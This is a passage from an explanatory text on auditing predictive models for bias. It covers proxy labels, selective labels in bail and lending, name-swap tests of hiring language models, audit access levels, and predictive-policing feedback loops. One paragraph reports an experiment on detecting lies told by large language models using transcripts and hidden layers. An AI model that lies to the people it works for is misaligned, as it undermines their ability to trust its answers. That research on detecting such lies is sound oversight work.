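The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes this as a first step towards a better product. It reports no results from patients whom a hospital selected using the new label.

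Diagnosed conditions are also an imperfect measure of illness. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how ill the Black patients were. Inputs, like labels, can reflect how much health care patients use rather than how ill they are. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to strokes, but both are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. Auditors using the checklist ask at the outset whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

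### Arrests as a record of offending

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by new arrests. Arrests can overstate how much a heavily policed group offends compared with everyone else, whereas medical spending understated the needs of Black patients.

Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 200 offenders in each. If police arrest half of the offenders in group A and a quarter of those in group B, the records show 100 offenders in A and 50 in B. A model can then be perfectly calibrated against arrests while giving group A an average risk of 10 percent and group B an average risk of 5 percent. The true figure is 20 percent for both. (If the model also helps decide where police patrol, its own output affects who gets arrested.)

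An auditor can calculate how uneven policing would have to be to explain a gap in rearrest rates. In ProPublica's figures, police arrested 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants again within two years. If every arrest followed a real offence and both groups reoffended at the same rate, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white ones. The calculation can't show whether they did. Obermeyer and colleagues could check medical spending against blood tests, but court files have no comparable record of undetected crime.

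An auditor can also use an outcome that depends less on the police. For example, courts directly observe whether a released defendant appears, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk of nonappearance when setting bail. This helps if the audit is about missed hearings, but they can't substitute for data on who commits violent crimes.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

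Selective labels are outcome data that exist only for people who received a particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned. A lender sees repayment only from borrowers it approved, and a hospital sees test results only for patients a doctor tested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive, especially where an earlier decision screened people in or out.

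Some missing outcomes are facts that nobody has checked, such as whether an untested patient has the disease, which a later test could show. Others are hypothetical, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a method that covers both cases. It leaves out selection rates, because an auditor can calculate those without knowing anyone's outcome.

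Calder Credit's repayment plan, which it gave to every borrower in arrears, did not have this problem. Its ordinary loans do. Suppose that Calder's loan model judges 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, with these results:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and did not repay | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 400 |
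| False negative rate if none of the refused would have repaid | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate if half would have repaid | 12% | 27% |
| False negative rate if all would have repaid | 22% | 43% |

The false negative rate here is the share that Calder refused among applicants who would have repaid. The auditor cannot calculate it for either group from Calder's records. The rate for Black applicants could be 43 percentage points higher than the rate for white applicants, or 22 points lower if all of the refused white applicants would have repaid and none of the refused Black applicants would. Yet the model has predictive parity, since 90 percent of the approved borrowers in each group repaid. If the auditor uses only files with a known outcome, they will calculate a false negative rate of zero for both groups, because everyone in those files got a loan.

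Retraining can make this worse. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them have good outcomes. When its developer retrains it on the accepted cases, the weight on that trait rises to the largest value allowed, because no accepted case counts against the trait and the rejected cases never enter the data.

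### Worst-case bounds and lenient judges

The safest response is to report the whole range, as in Calder's table. These worst-case bounds need no assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing, but they are wide when a lender or court turns many people away.

An auditor can reduce the uncertainty from missing outcomes when cases are randomly assigned to judges and some judges are more lenient than others. A judge who releases 90 percent of defendants leaves far fewer outcomes missing than one who releases 60 percent.

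Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to compare a model with human judges, by a method called contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 700 out of 1,000. The auditor ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and imagines detaining the riskiest 200 as well. The remaining 700 were all released, so the auditor can count how many missed court. If 120 did, compared with 160 of the stricter judge's 700, the model has done better at the same release rate.

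The 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained in this test, so strictly it evaluates the model and that judge together. The result is a good guide to the model alone only if the model would also have detained most of those 100. Its reliability also depends on how many cases the lenient judge heard. The test can't be used to estimate what would happen if a court released more than 90 percent of people.

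Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others applied the comparison of judges to a bail model in 2018. According to *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), the 2018 study showed that predictive algorithms can be more accurate than the judges and also reduce racial disparities.

### Measuring discrimination in New York bail decisions

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) examined how differently New York City judges treated Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The study counted missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended as misconduct. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Adjusting for differences between courtrooms and periods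 narrowed the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

To find out how much of the gap reflects different risk, they needed μ, the share of each group that would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. Of all white defendants, 20.4 percent were released and committed misconduct, and judges detained another 23.3 percent. So μ must lie between 20.4 percent, if none of those detained would have committed misconduct, and 43.7 percent, if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1 to 53.6 percent.

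To get a single figure, the economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates, as one would expect if they released riskier defendants. The economists then extended the curve to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which put μ at 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

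With μ, the auditor can work out how often judges released people who would have behaved well:

release rate among the well-behaved = (share of the group released without misconduct) / (1 − μ)

Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the release rate is (0.767 − 0.204)/(1 − 0.346), or 86 percent, for white defendants and 82 percent for Black defendants. Among those who would have committed misconduct, it is 0.204/0.346, or 59 percent, for white defendants and 53 percent for Black defendants. In these raw figures, the average of the two gaps, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, comes to about 4.7 points. After adjusting for courtroom and period, Arnold and colleagues put it at 4.2 points, or 62 percent of the 6.8-point gap in overall release rates. Judges could have closed the 4.2-point gap by releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

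The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Within a given court and period, chance decides which judge a defendant gets. New York rotates its judges through shifts, and statistical tests of defendants' recorded traits did not reject this assumption.
- The bail judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release.
- The curve keeps its shape beyond the most lenient judges. A straight line gave lower values of μ and a gap of 5.4 points.
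- Misconduct, as the records define it, is the right outcome.

The result does not depend heavily on the curve. If μ is 34.6 percent for white defendants, it would have to be 51.6 percent for Black defendants for the average gap to disappear. That 17-point difference is almost twice the largest one the economists estimated. Worst-case bounds based on judges who release 90 percent of defendants put the gap between 4 and 7 points.

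The choice of outcome is a weaker point because the main measure of misconduct includes arrests. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could explain some of the difference in recorded risk. Their method fills in missing outcomes but cannot correct those that the police recorded unevenly.

The same economists also tested a prediction model on these cases in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). They trained it on released defendants, without race as an input, and set its threshold to release 73 percent of defendants, as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The judges' gap was 4.2 points. So although a model can reduce racial disparities, as Kleinberg and colleagues found, an ordinary one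 may increase them.

Most of the 7.9 points came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The published estimates imply that the model would have released 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black ones. Among defendants who would have behaved well, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates are therefore strong evidence that the model applies different standards to the two races, but weak evidence against it for an auditor concerned only with needless detention.

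Selective labels caused less bias here than they could in theory. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower than the corrected one. Arnold and colleagues (2024, journal version 2025) found that correcting for missing outcomes cut a model's mean squared error by about 12 percent but hardly changed the measured discrimination. One likely reason is that New York judges release nearly three-quarters of defendants. A lender that refuses most applicants is missing many more outcomes, and cannot assume that the bias in its estimate is equally small.

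### When there is no lenient judge

If Calder's model refuses everyone below a fixed score, there is no lenient loan officer whose files an auditor could use. Calder could approve some applicants below that score at random to see whether they repay. Otherwise, the auditor needs stronger assumptions.

A common approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar people who were approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for this. Among people who look alike in the data, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have had a real chance of approval. The first condition fails if, for instance, a judge noticed something at the hearing that never entered the file. In that case the paper offers only a range of answers, and only for certain ways of counting errors. The second fails if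 Calder refuses everyone in the east of the city, because there are no approved people there to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw.

Researchers can also train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does. But the paper warns that these predictions will sometimes be wrong and can amplify bias. If a Calder auditor trained such a model on approved borrowers from the west, its errors could be largest for the people the audit is meant to protect.

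De-Arteaga and colleagues instead draw on cases where human experts make consistent decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered, so the researchers asked experts to judge what would have happened. The researchers do not treat these judgments as a single corrected set of outcomes, which is sensible because the experts may share the beliefs that led the doctors to stop treatment. If those beliefs are too pessimistic about some kinds of patient, the experts' answers will make the original decisions look right.

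## How much can an auditor learn without opening the model?

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing more. That is enough to measure a gap in selection rates between groups, because calculating those rates doesn't require knowing who repaid or reoffended. The auditor must test enough people and choose them well, and the model must treat the auditor's inputs the same way as everyone else's.

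### Testing a population

Suppose Calder Credit lets an outside auditor send applications to its original loan model, which uses only ZIP code. The auditor chooses a population, such as everyone who applied last year. They submit each application, record whether the model approves it, and note the applicant's race, which has to come from another source. Then they compare approval rates by race. In the earlier example, the model approves 20 percent of the 1,000 Black applicants and 80 percent of the 1,000 white applicants.

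The auditor's choice of population can determine the result. If the auditor submits only applications from the east of the city, the model refuses everyone and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero if the auditor invents profiles and gives Black and white applicants the same mix of addresses. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) explains why a representative set is hard for one auditor to assemble. Realistic inputs such as patient records and job applications are sensitive, data protection law restricts their use, public datasets may not resemble the people a model serves, and commercial providers charge for each query.

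### Changing only the name

A matched-pair test applies the method of the earlier résumé studies to a model. The auditor changes only the name or another signal of group to see whether the model responds to that signal. Calder's ZIP-code model would pass a test that changed only names, because it doesn't use them, even though it approves white applicants four times as often. A population test also picks up differences between the groups in address, income and work history. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that standard fairness software is designed for labelled data from a real population, whereas a matched-pair auditor has to create the test cases.

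In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

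GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It gave different answers within 1,396 of the pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. If names made no difference, chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. The 2.12-point gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment at 108 of the largest American companies.

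Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That is a broad conclusion, given that the study included only one older model and gave all 14 models the same prompt.

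A common objection is that names also signal class. A distinctively Black name may suggest that an applicant's parents had little money, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name can mix ancestry or class with wider cultural cues. If a model marks applicants down for seeming poor, the test would overstate a penalty for being Black, but it would understate a preference for Black applicants. An auditor could partly separate race from class by choosing Black and white names that people associate with similar incomes.

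Names are only one of the demographic signals in a CV. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine language models on 620 CVs whose stated languages were identical across versions. The models still recovered demographic cues from the prose, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757.

The newer models' preference for Black names may not hold in other tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. In each field, they put the same 12 profiles under 40 different names and asked the models to rate a person from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points against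 Black names to 0.2 in their favour. The ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points on the five-point scale.

To test their method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the medical rankings. When they added a gap of 0.50 places, they measured 0.48. They could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 places or less, so the rankings could still contain small disparities.

They also found that the design of a test can create or hide an effect. Candidates listed first in the prompt gained 0.11 places in the rankings, which was at least comparable to any racial difference in the study. The models always ranked the four applications equal when only the names differed, but they did the same when only a hobby differed. These ties were therefore not evidence about race, so the researchers had to use applications of varying quality.

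In a side test with reworded instructions, Black-named applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white-named ones, but the two groups had been given different applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the apparent effect of the wording shrank to 0.01. An auditor who relied on the first figure would have reported a bias caused by their own sampling.

### How many people does a test need?

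Suppose a model approves about 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, and the auditor tests n people from each group. The 95 percent margin of error for the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)/n)

A margin of error of two percentage points requires n = 0.49 × (1.96/0.02)², or about 4,700 people per group. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

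| Margin of error | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| ±10 points | 188 |
| ±5 points | 753 |
| ±2 points | 4,706 |
| ±1 point | 18,824 |

Equal groups are the efficient choice here. With 4,706 people in each group, the auditor needs about 9,400 in all. If the auditor sampled applicants at random and only one in ten was Black, the same margin would require about 25,700 people.

Matched pairs need fewer cases because the two applications are otherwise identical, so differences between applicants cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8 percent of pairs. At that rate, about 550 pairs give a margin of error of two points, which would be too wide to show much because the model's gap was also only about two points. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs, which gave a margin of about 0.3 points.

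These margins allow only for chance. A larger sample does nothing to correct a badly chosen population.

### When does it help to see inside?

Between black-box access and full inspection, there are several levels at which a provider could give an auditor more information. For Calder's applicant with a score of 0.87, they would be:

| Level of access | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve |
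| Score | 0.87 |
| Logit | 1.90, the logarithm of the odds 0.87/0.13 |
| Hidden layers | The intermediate numbers from which a neural network calculates the logit |
| Full access | The model's parameters, and perhaps its code and training data |

Auditors tend to ask for more access, and companies resist because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as one of three resources, along with data (the number of queries) and computing power.

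In their first experiment, the researchers trained 1,650 small neural networks to make yes-or-no predictions from five inputs, one of which was group membership. Each network learned from its own artificial dataset of 5,000 cases. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal predictions during training to give the networks a wide range of demographic parity gaps. They then trained another network, as the auditor, to estimate the gap from a set of queries and answers. They used 1,155 networks with known gaps to train the auditor and 253 others to test it.

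| Resource | Range | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 4 to 10 points, if the auditing network is at least moderately large |
| Computing power | 500 to 200,000 parameters in the auditing network | 2 to 10 points |
| Access | Decisions only, up to all hidden layers | 1 to 3 points |

Data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain what the auditor needs. Access to the internals helped mainly when the auditor had many queries but only a small network to analyse them with.

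The second experiment used 1,500 similar networks and a different task, checking whether a reported answer was really the model's response to the auditor's input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditing network ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a real one. With decisions alone, it scored 50 percent, no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the logit added 8 percentage points on average, the last hidden layer 6 and the first hidden layer 5, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

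In a third experiment, on detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer made up for having far fewer transcripts. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers ranked lies above honest replies 90 percent of the time. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the figure was 92 percent. With the most data and full access, the detectors averaged 99 percent on the kind of lie they had learned from but only 67 percent on other kinds.

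Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over all three resources, so a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals might allow more queries instead. That seems reasonable when the aim is to measure a gap. But the computing result depends on the auditor having a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from, and few auditors do. An auditor who only counts approvals needs very little computing power.

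Another experiment seems to favour access more strongly. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether a model's gap exceeded a tolerance of five points. Their auditor makes one query at a time and updates a running comparison:

Λ = ln(highest likelihood of the answers if the gap exceeds 5 points / highest likelihood if it does not)

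The auditor reports a violation when Λ rises to 2.77, which means the answers are 16 times as likely if the gap is above the tolerance as if it is within it. The auditor reports compliance when Λ falls to −1.56. The result is inconclusive if the auditor reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of test cases before Λ reaches either limit.

The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one model on each of two datasets, one from the American Community Survey (ACS) and one from Adult, an older collection.

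| Measure and dataset | Actual gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, ACS | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| True positive rate, ACS | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, mostly inconclusive |
| True positive rate, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751, mostly inconclusive | 2,757, mostly inconclusive | 2,512, mostly inconclusive |

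For selection rates in the ACS data, logits cut the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. There was no similar reduction for true positive rates, the share of actual high earners whom the model identified. When auditing selection rates without logits, an auditor who could stop early reached the correct verdict in 75 percent of runs and no verdict in the rest, whereas one who always used 4,000 queries was right every time.

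Goyal and colleagues had their auditor estimate the size of a gap, using the same measure at every level of access. In the study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the auditor only had to determine whether a gap exceeded a limit, and the quantity it measured changed with access. When logits were available, it compared the groups' average logits, using a separate tolerance, and treated the result as a proxy for a gap in decisions. Because a logit shows how far a person is from the threshold, the auditor can detect a difference in averages with fewer queries.

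Average scores and logits can differ between groups even when their approval rates are the same. Suppose half of Calder's white applicants score 0.87 and half 0.85, while half of its Black applicants score 0.99 and half 0.50. With a threshold of 0.86, Calder approves 50 percent of each group. But the average score is higher for white applicants (0.86 against 0.75), and the average logit is higher for Black applicants (2.3 against 1.8). An auditor could use logits as an early warning, but should confirm any finding about decisions by counting decisions.

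### Are the answers real?

A provider may treat an auditor differently from the public. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, but each depends on conditions an auditor can't always meet.

One option is to conceal the auditor's queries, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. Calder and the auditor might agree on 20,000 applications. Calder runs its model on all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of them so that it can't change them later. The auditor then collects 9,400 of the answers using private information retrieval, a form of encryption that lets Calder return an answer without learning which one the auditor requested. The auditor learns nothing about the other 10,600 answers.

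Because Calder doesn't know which answers count, it can't tailor its answers to the sample, and it would have to give many more false ones to hide a gap. The auditor also needs some independently verified answers. If a share s of Calder's answers is false and the auditor already knows the correct answers to k of the questions, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − s)^k, as long as Calder can't tell which answers the auditor knows. If 5 percent are false and the auditor knows 50, the chance is 92 percent.

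Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance that an auditor with 50 verified answers would catch a provider that concealed half of its gap. Concealing the queries raised that chance from 68 to 90 percent for race in the COMPAS data, and from 20 to 36 percent for sex in data on credit card customers. It rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent for language groups in a set of social media posts, where the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up 8 percent of the data.

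The encryption takes little computing time. Retrieving one answer from a database large enough for a million yes-or-no answers took about a millisecond. The harder requirements are that the provider must process a much larger set of cases and that a regulator must be able to make it take part. The agreed set must also represent the people the model serves. Since the provider knows the whole set, it could still give false answers for every case in it.

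A second safeguard is to pool audits among many users, such as hospitals, employers and campaign groups. Each queries the model with its own cases, keeps those cases private, and shares only four counts, which are the number of people tested and the number who received a favourable decision in each of two groups. Whoever combines the results must add up the counts before calculating the gap between the groups' approval rates. Suppose one user finds that Calder approves 9 of 10 white and 36 of 90 Black applicants, a gap of 50 percentage points. Another finds that it approves 45 of 90 white and 5 of 10 Black applicants, a gap of zero. The average of the two gaps is 25 points, but the combined counts give approval rates of 54 and 41 percent, a gap of 13 points.

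Pooling makes dishonest participants a risk, because members cannot check each other's counts. Biswas and colleagues propose that members report in rounds and give less weight to anyone whose new counts are inconsistent with their earlier ones. They do not compare members with one another, because honest members may test very different populations.

The test used a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with real gaps of 27, 15 and 6 points between men and women. Twenty honest auditors worked alongside between one and 19 dishonest ones. With a tolerance of five points, the pool wrongly passed the model in 97 percent of runs without the safeguard and 3 percent with it. All of the failures with the safeguard involved the 6-point gap.

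The method assumes that members have verified identities, that dishonest members do not coordinate, and that the provider answers the pool's queries as it would any customer's. Members also have to stay online through many rounds and pay for their own queries. Sharing counts reveals much less than sharing applications, but a formal privacy guarantee would need further protection.

Cryptographic proofs offer a more direct check that the audited model is the one in use. Calder would publish a digital fingerprint of its model and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof certifies mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer, without revealing anything else about the model. If the auditor's answers and ordinary applicants' decisions carry proofs for the same fingerprint, the same model produced both.

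Godinot and colleagues review several systems of this kind, including one from 2025 that certifies fairness on the data a model receives while in use. They note that such systems typically need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware can do a similar job, but then the auditor has to trust its manufacturer. A proof covers only the calculation, so it can't show that the test applications were typical or that Calder's loan officers followed the model's answer.

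### When the model changes

An accurate audit can still go out of date. Calder might retrain its model, replace it with a different type, or lower its threshold from 0.86 to 0.80. Full audits can take months, according to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), so a model may change before the audit is finished. The simplest response is to repeat the test for every new version, which takes about 4,700 people per group each time for a margin of two points.

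Ajarra and Basu study how an auditor could instead clear some updates in advance. The provider says which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from a sample of its answers and looks for candidates that have nearly the same gap. Finding one suitable replacement on a list of K candidates takes a sample on the order of:

(18/ε²) × ln(8K/δ)

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance that the method fails. For 1,000 candidates, an error of five points and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000. A list of a million candidates would raise it only to about 136,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and small experiments needed far fewer samples. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on data about students' performance. In both cases, the researchers replaced a simple logistic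 regression with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

The auditor must know what kinds of model the provider may adopt, and Ajarra and Basu prove that no sample is large enough if there is no limit on how flexible those models can be. The guarantee also assumes that the applicants stay similar. It covers only the gap, so an approved update could preserve a large gap or refuse different people than the previous model did.

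### A language model as auditor

Someone has to decide what to look for in all these tests. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could decide this. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients, to train eight models that predicted either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They made three flawed copies of each model and mixed the 24 copies with the eight originals.

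One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age who had a particular symptom. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and in the third, the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The subgroup flaw is the most relevant to a discrimination audit, because it affects people with a particular combination of traits and may barely change overall accuracy.

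The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but could not see the models' internals or which models were flawed. The researchers set the rules for judging the replies, then ran the audit three times on each of the 32 models. A typical run took 16 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Liu and Yang's own program found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it for those three kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors.

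GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On two neural networks, its formulas did about as well with queries alone as when it could also see the networks' weights, with an R² (the share of variation that the formula explained) of 0.947 and 0.951. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that internals add little when the task is to describe a model's outputs.

The weakness was that many reports were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 655 (60 percent) failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, such as a minor step in a model built from decision trees. But 164 reports, or 15 percent of those checked, described a problem that the researchers could not find in the model. The flawed models drew an average of 10 reports per run and the originals drew 17, so a long list of reports did not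 indicate that a model was flawed.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first on the list, which would help a human reviewer. Liu and Yang recommend that the language model propose problems and an ordinary program check each one with further queries before a person reads the list. Their test doesn't show how well this would work for an unexpected kind of flaw. The planted flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report.

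## How can predictive policing confirm its own predictions?

In predictive policing, a police force uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen and sends patrols there. The officers then find crimes and add them to the records, so each forecast affects the data behind the next one. An auditor who compares the forecasts with those records may conclude that the forecasts were accurate even if the patrols went to the wrong places.

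### Five kinds of feedback loop

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops into five kinds according to what a decision changes. These five kinds cover the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the model | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so its developer collects even less of their speech |
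| Individual | What a person is actually like | A news site's recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the data show about a person | A borrower's credit score rises after they repay a loan |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A lender charges a high-risk borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol |

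Predictive policing is mainly a model loop. It is a selective labels problem in which the force's own forecasts keep determining which outcomes it sees. Pagan and colleagues note that loops can reduce or increase bias, and that one system can contain several. For instance, if patrols deter burglars, an outcome loop lowers recorded crime in an area while the model loop raises it.

### The Oakland simulation

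In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they built a synthetic population with the city's demographics and estimated its drug use from a national health survey. They compared this estimate with police records for 2010.

The two maps were very different. Neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. (The article calls the records arrests, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a page of replies to critics from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains that they also included drug crimes that did not lead to an arrest.)

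Lum and Isaac fed the records into an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American sellers of predictive policing software. It divides a city into small squares and forecasts each square's crime rate at time t as:

rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum covers the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. The formula contains nothing about race or individuals, but it doesn't distinguish between a crime that a resident reported and one that officers found because the software sent them there.

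Running the algorithm for every day of 2011 would have exposed Black residents to targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. For people of other races, the rate would have been 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use hardly differed between these groups. According to an American Mathematical Society column, it was just over 15 percent for white people and slightly lower for the others.

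The first run had no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. The algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in them. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. Compared with the first run, the forecasts for targeted squares then rose increasingly far above those for other squares. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

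The 20 percent figure was an assumption, and nobody in Oakland was acting on the forecasts. The Markup (2021), an American newsroom, also notes that the study did not involve actual predictions. PredPol told Mic, a news site, that it excluded drug crime from its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. HRDAG replies that drug crime was useful for the study because a health survey exists to compare it with, and that other police records may be biased too.

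Critics also objected that people do not use drugs only where they live. HRDAG answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession. This is only a partial answer, since police are more likely to see outdoor drug use. The result of the second run depends on whether patrols actually add crimes to the records, not on the survey.

### Two areas and one officer

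*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for each crime on record in A and one black ball for each crime on record in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

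Suppose first that the areas have the same crime rate and that each starts with one ball. The officer should end up dividing the days equally. Now consider the next n crimes to enter the records. Any particular sequence with k crimes in A and n − k in B has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so:

P(k of the n crimes are in A) = 1/(n + 1)

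After 99 recorded crimes, area A is as likely to have had none of them as 50 or all 99. A's share of the records eventually settles, but chance determines the level. The crime rate affects only how quickly the records build up.

With other starting numbers, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If each area starts with 10 balls, A's final share has a 95 percent chance of being between about 29 and 71 percent. Larger starting counts make the final share vary less but preserve the initial imbalance. The two Oakland districts with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. With those starting counts, the first district would end up with about 62 percent of patrols even if both had the same amount of crime.

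Now let the officer find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If A's current share of the balls is x, its share of new balls is:

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

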